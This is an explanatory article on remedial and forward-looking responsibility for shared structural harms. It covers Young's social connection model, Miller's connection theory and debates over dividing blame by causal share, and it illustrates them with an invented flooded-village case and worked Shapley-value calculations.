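# Forward-looking remedial responsibility for shared structural harms

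## Blame for a harm and responsibility for repairing it

In moral and political philosophy, remedial responsibility is a special obligation to put a bad situation right. It falls on particular agents rather than equally on everyone, and an agent may be a person, a company, a state or any other body that can decide and act. Philosophers who write about it mostly study cases where the usual question of who did the damage has no answer or an unhelpful one. Typical examples are climate change, bad conditions in clothing factories and shortages of affordable housing. Many people contribute to each of these harms, most of them within the rules, and the harm continues until someone acts to address it.

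With shared structural harms, it is easy to confuse the question of who is to blame with the question of who must now repair the harm or stop it from happening again. This is because in most everyday disputes, the person at fault is also the one who must make the repair. For example, a driver who reverses into a neighbour's fence is at fault and also pays for the fence.

The person to blame for a harm may not be the person responsible for repairing it. Suppose a nine-year-old kicks a football through a window. The child may deserve a scolding, but the parents pay for the repair, even though they were indoors and could not have stopped the kick. The law has a similar idea, strict liability. As the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2003) explains in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, it can make people liable for harm they did not intend or could not control, including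 harm caused by someone under their command.

Suppose a stranger walks past a child struggling in a pond. The stranger did not push the child in, has no authority over the child, and may never learn how the accident happened. None of that matters while the child is in danger. The stranger can reach the child and so must try to help. Whoever is to blame, if anyone is, may be too far away to help or unable to swim.

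The parents and the stranger are both free of blame, but they have different kinds of responsibility. The parents' responsibility is backward-looking, which means answering for something already done, through blame, punishment or compensation. Once they have paid, the matter is settled. Young therefore places strict liability, alongside ordinary fault, in what she calls the liability model. This model assigns responsibility by tracing a harm to particular agents, who in the standard case acted voluntarily and with adequate knowledge.

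The stranger has a forward-looking responsibility, which is a duty to bring about or prevent some future state of affairs, whether or not one is to blame for the present one. Young notes in *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2005) that people already use the word this way when they say a teacher has responsibilities without accusing the teacher of anything. Such a responsibility is for an outcome more than for an act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), it leaves agents to judge for themselves how to reach the result, so the stranger may wade in, throw a rope or run for a lifeguard. But Young, following the political philosopher Robert Goodin, observes that someone can follow every moral rule and still fail in a responsibility by not achieving a result that was within reach.

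Some writers use "remedial" as another word for "forward-looking". David Miller, the political theorist who popularized the term, means something narrower, an obligation that singles out certain agents. In an example of his that Brooks retells in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, a child has gone missing. Everyone nearby has some reason to join the search, even those with no connection to the child, but the child's parents have a further reason. Miller used the example to argue about nationality, but it applies equally well here. A lone stranger who sees a child drowning in a pond is also singled out, as the only person close enough to help. If there are ten strong swimmers around the pond, nothing singles out any of them, and each may wait for another to jump in.

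The past still matters to forward-looking responsibility. Young grants that blaming people can serve the future by deterring others, and that anyone who wants to change an ongoing process should study its history. But forward-looking and backward-looking inquiries differ in purpose. Iwaki's *Economic Misery, Ecological Unsustainability, and the Remedial Responsibility of the Global Affluent* (2024) contrasts them by where the reasoning begins. Reparatory reasoning begins with who contributed to or gained from a process and who lost, and ends with a transfer of gains to cover the losses, usually in proportion. Remedial reasoning begins with a situation too bad to leave alone and moves to the question of who should deal with it, which may be a contributor, a beneficiary, or merely an agent with the means to help.

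### Five landowners and a flooded village

An invented case helps separate blame for a harm from responsibility for repairing it. Five landowners, A to E, own wetland upstream of a village. A drained 30 hectares; B, C and D drained 20 each; and E drained 10. All of it was legal. The wetland held back winter rain and released it slowly. Without it, the water comes down the valley at once, and the village now floods every winter.

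It is hard to settle who is to blame, because no one broke a rule. Perhaps the landowners should have foreseen the flooding, and perhaps the fault can be defensibly divided among them, but that would take an argument. The question of who is responsible for repairing the harm is more urgent, because the village will flood again next winter.

Even if no one is to blame for a harm, someone may still have to repair it. The opposite would follow only if the blameworthy alone owed repair, and the stranger at the pond is a counterexample to that. Young thought people often draw this mistaken conclusion, because when they cannot trace an outcome to anybody's act, they tend to treat it as a misfortune to live with. Miller, as Brooks reports, starts from the premise that some deprivation is so bad that it is morally unacceptable to leave people in it, and that where a remedy exists, somebody must be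 responsible for providing it. A reader who thinks that losses should generally stay with whoever suffers them will not grant this for every loss, and a wet kitchen is a less clear case than a drowning child. Miller's premise is strongest for grave harms. Yearly flooding of people's homes is presumably grave enough, though someone who disputes the landowners' duty could reasonably begin by questioning that.

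Causing a harm does not by itself settle who should repair it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two politically opposed examples of arguments that move directly from one to the other. David Lyons argues that the United States helped to cause poverty and racism and must therefore create opportunities for poor people and minorities. David Schmidtz moves just as directly from the claim that the poor are causally responsible for many of their own problems to a conclusion about who should solve them. But Goodin points out that the agent who caused a harm is sometimes not the agent who can now remedy it. For example, whoever drained the most land may have no means of holding the water back. Ability cannot decide the matter alone either, since it seems unfair to put the whole burden on whoever is most competent. Most disputes about remedial responsibility involve this tension between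 fairness and effectiveness.

### Structural harm and structural injustice

The flood is a structural harm: many agents produce it by acting within ordinary rules and incentives, and no single identifiable wrong lies behind it. Young's best-known real-life example of such a harm is from the housing market. In her 2003 lecture she describes Sandy, a single mother of two whose building a developer has bought to convert into condominiums. Sandy works in a suburban shopping mall and already travels more than three hours a day by bus. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can look further afield, and after two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat. The landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, which she can no longer pay, and she may end up homeless.

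Sandy's situation could have happened without anyone mistreating her, and one letting agent went out of his way to help. The landlord had every right to sell. Demand from young professionals who prefer city centres makes it profitable for investors to convert old buildings, but those professionals are also only looking for somewhere to live. Young still refuses to call the result bad luck, because anyone who knows how such a market works can predict that it will leave some people in Sandy's position.

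Young calls Sandy's situation a structural injustice, which is a narrower idea than structural harm. By her 2005 definition, a structural injustice exists when actions within institutions combine to put large groups of people under systematic threat of domination, or of losing the means to develop and use their capacities, while giving other people power over them or abundant resources. Jonathan Wolff, in the first chapter of Browne and McKeown's *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), argues that a structural harm can exist without any injustice, though he allows that such cases may be rare. Drivers who each take the quickest route can cause gridlock that none of them wanted, and households that burn fallen wood from the forest can pollute the air for everyone, including themselves. These outcomes are bad, but it is hard to say who has suffered an injustice.

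Wolff also doubts that Young's definition distinguishes structural harm from injustice correctly. It seems to require winners as well as losers, and Wolff sees no reason why one group's deprivation must always be another's gain. He suggests that a structural harm can become an injustice in other ways, for example by falling on people who were already disadvantaged or by upsetting plans that those harmed had good reason to rely on.

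Whether the flooded village suffers an injustice therefore depends on facts missing from the description. Young's definition probably fits if the villagers are poor and cannot move while the landowners do well out of the drained land, but it does not fit if the villagers are rich and the floods reach only their tennis courts. Young built her social connection model for structural injustice, so anyone applying it to a structural harm that is not an injustice has to explain why it also applies there. Wolff thinks society has strong reason to act in either case.

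### Ground, stringency and demandingness

People who agree that the landowners may have a duty to help the village, although none of them did wrong, can still disagree about much else, and it helps to identify what they disagree about. Barry and Macdonald's *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?* discusses what shoppers owe to badly treated workers, but its vocabulary applies to any special responsibility.

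The ground of a duty is the reason it falls on a particular agent. The parents' ground for paying the glazier is that the child is in their charge, and the stranger's ground for going into the pond is being able to reach the child in time. The landowners have several possible grounds. They contributed to the flooding by draining the land, they may have profited from doing so, and they may be well placed to hold the water back. These grounds need not all apply to the same landowner, which causes much of the difficulty.

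Stringency is how strongly the duty binds. An agent with a stringent duty cannot easily justify neglecting it by appealing to the burden of fulfilling it or to a greater good that neglecting it would bring. Neglect also creates further requirements, such as making amends.

Demandingness is how much the agent has to do. Barry and Macdonald treat it as independent of how serious the duty is. Someone who borrows a ladder must return it when the owner needs it, even when it is inconvenient, but returning it takes only ten minutes. Someone who promises to spend the summer helping a friend rebuild a house has taken on a lot of work, but a parent's sudden illness would excuse them from keeping the promise.

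The same goes for the valley. E could have a small share of the work and no good excuse for avoiding it, while a neighbour with a much larger share might be entitled to put it off in a bad year. A landowner who asks "Why me?" is challenging the ground of the duty, and one who asks "Why so much?" is objecting to its demandingness. A landowner who accepts both the duty and its size may still plead that the bank is about to call in a loan, which concerns the duty's stringency.

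Barry and Macdonald observe that merely contributing causally to a harm may be a reasonable ground for making someone repair it, but is an implausible ground for punishing or blaming them. So we can consistently tell A that draining the land was no offence, but that A should help to pay because the drainage is part of the reason the village floods. Barry and Macdonald use this point to defend a broader version of the liability model than the one Young criticises. In their version, an agent can be liable for a harm without intending it, provided that the agent could reasonably have foreseen it and could have avoided contributing without great burden. If they are right, backward-looking responsibility covers more structural harms than Young allowed, and the landowners' liability depends partly on what they could have known when they dug the ditches.

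### Where the idea came from

Young credits the forward-looking emphasis partly to the philosopher Hans Jonas, whose *The Imperative of Responsibility* appeared in English in 1984. Goodin's related work *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985) traces special duties to other people's vulnerability to one's actions. In 1998 he defended the welfare state on openly practical grounds, arguing that society should take on certain responsibilities together because that is by far the most effective way to meet them.

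Miller set out his theory in *Distributing responsibilities* (2001) and expanded it in a book, *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007). Young presented an early version of hers in her 2003 lecture, under the name "political responsibility", and by 2005 was calling it the social connection model. Her fullest statement, *Responsibility for Justice*, came out in 2011, after her death in August 2006. The two lines of work seem to have had little to do with each other. Iwaki knows of no place where Young draws on Miller's theory, although Young does criticise his views on nationality. Goodin and Christian Barry argued in 2021 that Young had drawn the contrast between looking back and looking forward too sharply.

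### From a shared duty to particular tasks

If the landowners must act together, we still need to work out what each of them must do. Miller (2008) warns in *Global Justice and Climate Change* that when a duty falls only on "human beings collectively", no particular person or group has a definite obligation, and each can pass it to someone else. He proposes looking for principles that specify what each agent should do. Working this out takes six steps, both for the village and for the risks from artificial intelligence, though it is much harder for the latter.

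1. Test whether blame can be divided by causal share, the fraction of the harm that some stated method credits to each contributor. If it can, and if the contributors were at fault, the liability model may be all that the village needs.
2. Decide who shares the duty. On Young's social connection model, everyone who contributes by their actions to an unjust process does.
3. Choose the grounds that link particular agents to the remedy. Miller's connection theory allows several, among them causing the harm, benefiting from it and being able to help.
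4. Set the size of each share, which may involve weighing one landowner's large contribution against another's greater means.
5. Turn the shares into tasks that somebody can carry out and others can check. Miller does this for climate change in two stages, with costs going first to states and then, by each state's own rules, to its citizens.
6. Decide what happens if some refuse. If D will not pay, the other four may have to cover D's part, or do exactly what they agreed to and no more, or they may be entitled to do less.

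## Checking whether blame can be divided by causal share

Asking who caused the harm is a sensible first step even when the harm is shared. If the liability model fits the case, it determines who owes a remedy and often how much.

Young takes the model's three conditions from legal reasoning about fault: a causal link to the harm, voluntary action and adequate knowledge. Agents who can show that they had no choice, or that their ignorance was excusable, usually bear less responsibility or none. A company can meet the conditions just as a person can, if we can treat it as a single agent. Young also wants clear rules of evidence for establishing the causal link and judging the agent's motives.

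Young considers the model indispensable and applies it to the clothing industry, her main example. In the factories she describes, workers as young as 13 or 14 may work 10 to 16 hours a day in the busy season, often for far less than the legal minimum wage. She thinks the authorities should punish owners who break local labour law, and that a state that fails to do so deserves blame, as do managers who put output above workers' health. In each case we can identify an agent, a wrong and a victim.

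The model works less well for parties further removed from the factory. An owner may reply that competitors would undercut any factory that paid more, and that the exporters who place the orders are under heavy pressure from the big brands. Young finds these replies plausible in many cases. In one of her examples, the American retailer J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The firms with the most power over this system may never deal with the workers. Young thinks it is usually inappropriate to blame these firms for the harm, but also inappropriate to let them say it has nothing to do with them.

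### How much of the flood belongs to each landowner

The causal link sounds like the easiest of the three conditions to establish. The flooded village is a good test because its invented facts are simple. Landowners A to E legally drained 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10 hectares. Suppose the village stays dry until they have drained 60 hectares between them, then floods every winter, no worse at 100 hectares than at 60.

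Under the standard legal test, the but-for test, a person's act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, writes the same idea as a subtraction, the value of the world with the agent minus its value without them. Without A's ditches, 70 hectares would still be drained. Without B's the figure is 80, and without E's it is 90. The village floods whichever landowner's ditches are removed, so each landowner's share is zero, although the five of them caused the flood together.

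*Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) discusses a problem familiar to lawyers. Two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire would have destroyed alone. Each person can truthfully say that the house would have burned without their fire.

We could instead divide blame for the flood by area, which gives 30, 20, 20, 20 and 10%. This requires only a map, but it treats every hectare as equally harmful, when the first 50 hectares alone would have done no harm. If each hectare added the same amount of damage, the but-for test would also give A 30%, and the two methods would agree on every share, but damage in the valley does not rise this way. Van Velthoven and van Wijck argue in *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* that the crucial distinction in cases with several causes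 is whether the risks are additive.

Ferey and Dehez recommend the Shapley value, a method from game theory that takes the threshold into account. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953. The five landowners could drain their land one after another in 120 different orders. In each order, the whole flood is attributed to the landowner who brings the total to 60 hectares. Each landowner's share is the fraction of orders in which the flood is attributed to them.

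- A tips the balance only by going third or fourth. Going third, A always does so, because any two of the others have drained 30 or 40 hectares and A adds 30. That makes 24 orders. Going fourth, A does so unless B, C and D have all gone already and reached 60 without help, which leaves 18 orders. The total is 42 out of 120, or 35%.
- E adds only 10 hectares, so the others must have drained exactly 50. This happens only when E goes third, after A and one of B, C and D. There are 12 such orders, or 10%.
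- B, C and D split the other 66 orders equally. Each gets 22, or 18.3%.

These shares add up to the whole flood and look reasonable, but they hold only for a threshold of 60 hectares. Suppose the remaining wetland soaks up more water than anyone thought, and the village floods only at 95 hectares. Any four landowners drained at most 90, so all five were necessary, and whoever goes last always triggers the flood. Each goes last in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each share is 20%, and E now owes as much as A, who drained three times as much land. Under the but-for test, each landowner caused none of the flood at a threshold of 60 and all of it at 95.

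A threshold of 75 hectares gives different shares. Now only A was necessary, since the other four together drained 70 hectares. A crosses the threshold whenever it goes fourth or fifth, which is 40% of the orders. In the rest, whoever goes fourth crosses it, and B, C, D and E are equally likely to be fourth. Each of them therefore gets 15%, even though E drained half as much as B.

| Method | Flood begins at | A | B, C, D (each) | E | Total |
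|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By area | any threshold | 30% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| But-for | 60 ha | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| But-for | 75 ha | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| But-for | 95 ha | 100% | 100% | 100% | 500% |
| Shapley | 60 ha | 35% | 18.3% | 10% | 100% |
| Shapley | 75 ha | 40% | 15% | 15% | 100% |
| Shapley | 95 ha | 20% | 20% | 20% | 100% |

The landowners did the same thing in every row. Only the counting method and the valley's threshold change, and perhaps nobody knows that threshold. It may also vary with the winter. Someone with good enough records could put a probability on each threshold and average the shares, though a landowner whose bill depends on those probabilities will probably dispute them.

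### Is there a correct method?

Ferey and Dehez argue for the Shapley value on the ground that it is the only rule that meets four requirements. First, the shares add up to the whole loss. Second, someone who adds nothing to the harm any group would cause pays nothing. Third, people who play the same part in causing the harm pay the same. Fourth, when a harm has separate parts, dividing them one at a time gives the same shares as dividing them all at once.

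Their example is a salmon pond that becomes lethal above 75 units of a chemical. One firm pours in 50 units, and two others pour in 30 each. The but-for test puts the whole loss on the firm that poured 50, although its 50 units alone would not have killed the fish. The Shapley value assigns that firm two-thirds of the loss and the others a sixth each, which seems fairer.

E might disagree at a threshold of 75 hectares, where the Shapley value assigns E the same share as B because they are decisive equally often. Dividing by area violates the requirement that people who play the same part bear the same share only if "the same part" means the same effect on the outcome. Someone who thinks people should answer for how much they did, rather than for how often it would have been decisive, can reasonably prefer division by area.

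Other methods produce numbers that are not shares of a bill. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) uses a definition by Chockler and Halpern, in which we count how many changes it would take to make a person's act decisive, add one, and divide 1 by the result. In an 11–0 vote, five voters would have to switch before any single vote was decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each voter on the winning side has a degree of 1. With the flood threshold at 60, A, B, C and D each have a degree of 1/2 and E has 1/3. These degrees add up to more than 2, whereas shares of a bill would add up to 1.

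Harms without a threshold raise a further difficulty, because we have to decide what to compare the agent's conduct with. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, imagine two firms, each with permission to emit 10 units of pollution. One emits 15 and the other 25, and the loss is the square of their total emissions, or 1,600. If the smaller polluter had kept to its limit, the loss would have been 1,225, so its excess caused 375. If it had emitted nothing, the loss would have been 625, so its activity caused 975. If a court can measure neither figure, it may treat the smaller polluter as the cause of the entire 1,600.

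Lando and Schweizer report near agreement among scholars that courts compare careless conduct with careful conduct. The landowners kept within the law, so if the law sets the standard of care, this comparison leaves no excess harm to attribute to them. The percentages in the table all depend on a different comparison, between the drained valley and an undrained one.

Better data would not always make it possible to divide blame by causal share. *Causality and Association* (2007) gives figures for lung cancer among smokers who worked with asbestos. It attributes 5 of every 65 cases to asbestos alone, 10 to smoking alone and 50 to the two acting together. Asbestos therefore contributed to 55 of the 65 cases, and smoking to 60. Even if everyone accepts these numbers, they do not show how to split the 50 between them.

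Legal systems often fall back on equal shares. Bruno Deffains's introduction to a 2022 reissue of Ferey and Dehez's *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016) describes the French approach, in which contributors who are not at fault pay according to their causal role or, failing that, equally. Equal division lets a court close the case, but it makes E pay as much for the flood as A.

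The valley example involves only five landowners, whereas Iwaki considers global poverty and environmental damage, to which most of the world's affluent people contribute. He uses the term "disentanglement problem" for the difficulty of working out how, and how much, each agent contributes to such a system. This is a problem for reparatory reasoning, which usually calls for payment in proportion to contribution or gain. Treating whole countries or companies as the contributors does not remove it. Iwaki quotes Miller's view that no algorithm could resolve disputes about how to distribute responsibility, and he suggests that those affected might settle them by democratic discussion, or agree that the exact proportions do not matter.

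The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of landowners. Five landowners can form 31 different groups, but thirty could form more than a billion. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) offers a shortcut to Shapley-like weights for losses that spread through a network, but someone still has to know the network.

### Other signs that the model does not fit

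Sometimes the causal shares are clear but nobody did wrong. Young points out that the liability model treats a harm as a departure from a normal and acceptable background, whereas structural harms often come from that background. Blame also needs more than causation. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, holds that an act can be one of the causes of a harm without making a difference to whether it happens, but that people are blameworthy for the harm only if their poor quality of will helped cause it. On this view, all five landowners may have caused the flood, but those who did not know that draining would harm the village, and would have cared if they had known, are not to blame for it.

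In other cases nobody can trace the effects. *Responsibility for Climate Change* (Francis, 2020) adapts an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan in which thousands of factories release a pollutant that is harmless in small amounts. It spreads so evenly around the world that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from any one factory, yet together the factories make many people ill. Kagan replies that each molecule does a tiny harm, and that these harms add up. But as Julia Nefsky objects, a factory releases the same number of molecules whether or not the others exist, and it would harm nobody if it were the only one. The size of its contribution therefore cannot explain why it does wrong.

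The model also suits finished harms better than continuing ones. A robbery is over by the time a court hears about it. In the valley, full compensation for last winter's damage would leave the ditches in place, so the harm could continue. The model is even harder to apply to a harm that has not yet begun, because Ferey and Dehez compare a loss that has already happened with hypothetical ones, and before the first flood every loss is hypothetical.

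Finally, some contributors may be dead or unable to pay. *Responsibility and blame* describes Suzy and Billy throwing stones that hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment, when either stone would have broken it. Each is responsible to degree 1/2, which suggests that each owes $50, but if Billy is broke, Ned's loss is still $100. Similarly, if A has died and left no estate, about a third of the valley's remedy has no one to pay for it, however carefully A's share was calculated. This is a shortfall, a part of the remedy that no one's share covers or that the assigned agent cannot provide.

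None of these signs is conclusive. Courts deal with bankrupt defendants every day. But the valley could easily show all of them at once.

### Barry and Macdonald's wider version of liability

Barry and Macdonald think that Young gives up on liability too early. She ties it to the but-for test, under which people are liable only if the harm would not have occurred, or would have been less, without something they did. She observes that many people who seem to contribute to structural injustice do not meet this condition. Barry and Macdonald agree, but see no reason to accept the condition, which many legal theorists reject. If ten people push a rock down a hill onto a car when any five could have moved it, none of the ten was necessary. But it would be absurd to let them all off, and the law can hold them jointly liable, so that the car's owner may recover the full cost from any one of them.

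Ordinary judgment seems to support them. Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2013) point out in *Attributing Responsibility* that people sometimes hold members of a group responsible even when their contributions made no relevant difference. The legal NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", also fits the rock. Under this test, an act is a cause if it belongs to a group of acts that was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. Together, A, B and E drained exactly the threshold of 60, so the three were enough to cause the flood but no two of them were. C or D could replace B in the group, so all five are causes of the flood, though the test does not measure anyone's share.

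Barry and Macdonald then accept a looser link between agent and harm. Their test is whether the agent's contribution was foreseeable and easily avoidable, and what agents could have found out with reasonable effort counts as well as what they knew. Clothing companies long argued that conditions in their subcontractors' factories were beyond their control, and campaigners answered that the companies should build systems to monitor those conditions. By the same reasoning, the landowners cannot plead ignorance if a hydrologist could have warned them for a modest fee, or once the first flood has happened.

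This deals with several of the difficulties. Liability can cover ongoing harms because it can rest on what agents are doing now as well as on what they did. Having followed accepted norms is not a sufficient defence, since the inquiry is meant to establish what the norms ought to be. For effects that nobody can trace, Barry and Macdonald cite the legal theorist Gunther Teubner, who proposes that when a network as a whole has clearly caused some damage, each member should pay according to its share in the network. Some tort theorists would also shift the burden of proof, for instance when several companies made the same harmful product and nobody knows whose product injured whom.

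So the wider version probably makes all five landowners liable, at least from the first flood onwards, even though the but-for test gives each of them zero. This is an advantage of the wider version, and Young's discussion does little to rule that version out. She considers one extended account, Christopher Kutz's theory of complicity, but Barry and Macdonald complain that she dismisses it as a variant of the liability model without engaging with its detail.

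The size of each share is still unsettled. Teubner's proposal amounts to dividing by area and has the same advantages and objections. Someone still has to decide who belongs to the network and how to measure a share in it. Under the wider version, some contributors may also not be liable. If E lives off those 10 hectares and would be ruined by letting them flood, E could not have stopped draining them without great loss. If A is dead, A's share is still missing. A water company with a half-empty reservoir upstream has no liability because it drained nothing, although it may be best able to keep the village dry.

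Barry and Macdonald accept that there are gaps. They expect the capacity to monitor and coordinate to develop very slowly, especially where it depends on new international institutions, and they think the solidarity Young recommends may help in the meantime. But they want it to build on liability rather than compete with it.

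## Deciding who shares the duty: Young's social connection model

The wider version of liability covers the landowners but not the water company upstream. The second step is to decide who belongs in the group that must deal with the flooding, which might include the company, the mills that buy the landowners' grain, and even the villagers. Under Young's social connection model, the group includes everyone whose actions contribute to the unjust process, including people who did nothing wrong.

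### The demand on shoppers

Young built the model to explain why a demand that many people thought absurd made sense. Campaigners against sweatshops handed out leaflets outside Gap, Nike and Disney shops, asking customers to take responsibility for conditions in distant factories. They made the same demand of universities that sell clothing with their names on it and of city governments that buy clothing in bulk. Customers could truthfully answer that they did not employ the workers and that the factory owners were to blame. But the demand persuaded many people, and in April 2003 Milwaukee's city council voted unanimously to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met certain labour standards.

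In one of its supply chains, J.C. Penney bought finished clothes from an American importer. The importer sent the specifications to an exporter in the Philippines, which hired a local contractor, which organised a set of small factories. Those factories gave some of the sewing to people working at home, so six transactions separated a home worker from the person who wore the clothes. Workers' wages often come to less than 6% of the retail price. The big brands usually make large profits, while the small subcontractors are often close to insolvency.

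Young rejects two simpler ways of deciding who owes these workers anything. Rawls and Miller hold that duties of justice bind only people who live under the same political institutions, so a shopper in Chicago would have no such duty to a seamstress in Manila. Young replies that national borders result more from power than from moral right, and that people who trade across them rightly expect fair terms. Peter Singer and Peter Unger hold instead that everyone has the same duty to reduce suffering wherever it occurs, up to the point where they begin to suffer themselves. Young thinks this leaves out the special obligations that come with particular relationships, and she cites critics who find it too demanding.

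Young wants a relationship that is wider than citizenship but narrower than common humanity, and finds it in the work of the philosopher Onora O'Neill. O'Neill argues that we have obligations to everyone whose activity we take for granted when we act. A student who buys a cheap T-shirt assumes that somebody has sewn it and somebody else has shipped it. By acting on that assumption, the student has in practice made a commitment to those people. Young adds that people who take part in a scheme with unfair terms should help to make the terms fair. Most of the problems with her model arise because some people take part in a scheme without having any power over its terms.

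### How the model differs from liability

In her 2006 article, Young lists five features that separate the social connection model from liability. One is that the model does not isolate culprits. When a factory manager hires thugs to beat workers, a court should convict the manager and the thugs. But Young insists that convicting them does not release the brands that sell the factory's clothes, or the people who buy them, from responsibility.

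Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, answer that holding one party liable does not release the others. Suppose an owner keeps a dangerous workshop because the companies that buy from it keep demanding faster delivery at lower cost. The owner's liability does not reduce theirs. This is logically right, so the difference between the liability model and Young's social connection model must lie in the aim of the inquiry. A court can stop once it has decided whether the defendant did it, but campaigners who want better factories have to look further.

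The model can also be used to judge background conditions that are treated as normal when assigning liability. Young's examples include the fashion seasons, which most producers and shoppers help maintain, and big companies' habit of giving more money and attention to advertising than to the people who make the clothes. Launching a spring collection breaks no rule, and most people follow such conventions without thinking about them. Another background condition is unemployment, which is so high in many places where sweatshops operate that even the worst jobs attract several applicants.

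Third, the model is forward-looking. Campaigners rarely ask for a bad factory to close, because two more are likely to open elsewhere. Young sees no point in seeking compensation in proportion to each participant's contribution, because nobody can trace how large it was.

Barry and Ferracioli think that a forward-looking account is too lenient on agents who failed to do their part in the past. Suppose the brands do nothing for the next 20 years, and millions of workers suffer as a result. If all that matters is what agents can now achieve, the brands' inaction gives them no heavier duty than a newcomer has. A government that had wasted its money on weapons could claim it lacked funds and leave more careful governments to pay most of the cost of improving its factories. Agents who expect that their failures won't count against them later also have less reason to act now.

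Young can answer part of this by allowing blame for neglecting the duty while still denying that the duty comes from blame. Gunnemyr, in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* (2020), points out that Young's comparison with roles supports this answer. A chief executive who takes over a failing company is not at fault for its troubles but would be at fault for ignoring them. The concession seems right, but as Barry and Ferracioli say, it brings Young closer to the liability model.

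The fourth feature is that participants share the responsibility. Young borrows the philosopher Larry May's distinction between collective and shared responsibility. A corporation can be collectively responsible for something without any of its employees being responsible for it, whereas each person bears part of a shared responsibility, even though nobody can say exactly which part. So a shopper cannot leave the matter entirely to "the industry".

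Finally, participants can discharge the responsibility only by acting together. One shopper who refuses to buy sweatshop clothes will not change conditions in the factories. Young therefore calls the responsibility political, by which she mainly means that people have to talk in public and persuade each other to change the rules. She thinks governments are often a good means of doing this, but not the only one.

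### Why the workers belong to the group

The workers take part in the garment trade, so Young includes them among those who share the duty. This looks harsh because, in a dispute about liability, pointing to something the victim did usually serves to excuse somebody else. Young thinks her model avoids this, since calling on the workers doesn't reduce anyone else's duty.

Young's reasons for including the workers are mostly practical. They have the strongest interest in change, they know what happens on the factory floor, and they know each other. Young cites research on employer-sponsored monitoring schemes, which often achieve little, or even harm the workers, when they leave the workers out. Outsiders can also misjudge what the workers want. For example, a boycott may eliminate jobs that the workers would rather keep. According to Bulgan and Gentile's *Structural Injustice in Contemporary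 Political Theory* (2024), the political theorist David Owen adds that justice requires giving the people most affected a central role in these decisions, which is also a source of useful knowledge.

Young knows that many workers cannot organise safely, because employers threaten, sack, beat and sometimes kill those who try. She concludes that such workers can meet their responsibility only if others, often far away and better off, publicise their complaints, put pressure on those who block their unions and send the workers money or supplies.

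The philosopher Carol Gould objects that the model still comes close to encouraging victim-blaming. Gunnemyr thinks Young has a partial answer, because workers often can do something. He credits a union campaign with most of the recent improvement for garment workers in Cambodia, where conditions went "from terrible to just really bad". But this example shows only that some victims can act.

### How much each member should do

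In 2005 Young left open whether everyone in the group bears the same responsibility. She also conceded that most people take part in many harmful processes and cannot work on them all. Her later writing offers four "parameters" for thinking about what to do. Maeve McKeown, a political theorist who has since written a book revising Young's theory, restates them in *Responsibility* (2022). Each parameter applies to someone in the garment supply chain.

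- Power is the capacity to change the injustice. J.C. Penney's specifications pass down the whole supply chain, so the company could add working conditions to them and check that its suppliers comply.
- Privilege is how much an agent benefits from the injustice. A middle-class shopper gains from cheap clothes and, as McKeown notes, can more easily buy ethically made ones than a working-class shopper can.
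- Interest is how far the injustice affects an agent, or how much the agent cares about it. A sewing worker has a great deal to gain and could join a union, if the employer does not answer unions with violence.
- Collective ability is whether an agent already belongs to an organisation that could influence the injustice. Students at a university that sells sweatshirts with its name on them can use their student union to press the university to change supplier.

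These parameters can point in different directions. The retailer has far more power than the sewing worker and far less interest in change. Young gives no weights for combining the parameters, and she means them only to guide people's reasoning. McKeown agrees, telling The Irish Times (2024) that people must have room to decide for themselves what to do. This approach suits a shopper choosing which campaign to join, but a village that needs a flood bank by November needs more, because everyone can think about their position without settling who will build it.

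### What counts as taking part

Who shares the duty depends on what counts as contributing to an unjust process, and Barry and Ferracioli complain that Young does not define this. She left her last book, *Responsibility for Justice*, unfinished. Gunnemyr lists cases that she does not settle, including a public employee whose salary comes partly from taxes on the clothing trade, a shareholder who sells all their shares, and someone who moves to the forest and cuts all ties with society.

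The size of the group depends heavily on the definition of contributing. Hardly any shoppers contribute if contributing means making a difference to the outcome, but many more do if it means joining a causal process or passing the NESS test. Barry and Ferracioli point out that courts already use such ideas to establish liability, so Young cannot adopt one of them and still claim that liability does not cover shoppers.

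In *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of Responsibility* (2018), McKeown tries to clarify what Young means by connection. On her reading, as Gunnemyr reports it, agents are connected to an injustice when their actions reproduce the practices behind it. The idea of reproduction comes from the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who compares social structures to a language. Someone who asks for the salt in grammatical English also helps to keep English going, without intending to. Similarly, someone who buys a T-shirt relies on the ordinary practices of the clothing trade and so helps to keep them going.

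This definition avoids having to measure the effect of a single purchase. It also settles some of Gunnemyr's cases. The public employee is connected through buying clothes, whatever the source of their salary, and the person in the forest stops being connected once they stop buying anything. But it makes the group that shares the duty enormous. McKeown concludes that in a global economy our political responsibility is "limitless", because nobody can avoid reproducing structural injustice.

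### Outsiders who could help

Gunnemyr mainly objects to how Young's model decides who shares responsibility. He divides the model into two principles. Under the limiting principle, an agent shares the responsibility for challenging an unjust process if and only if that agent takes part in it. Under the allocative principle, the four parameters determine roughly what each of these agents should do. He argues that the limiting principle includes some agents who do not share the responsibility and excludes some who do.

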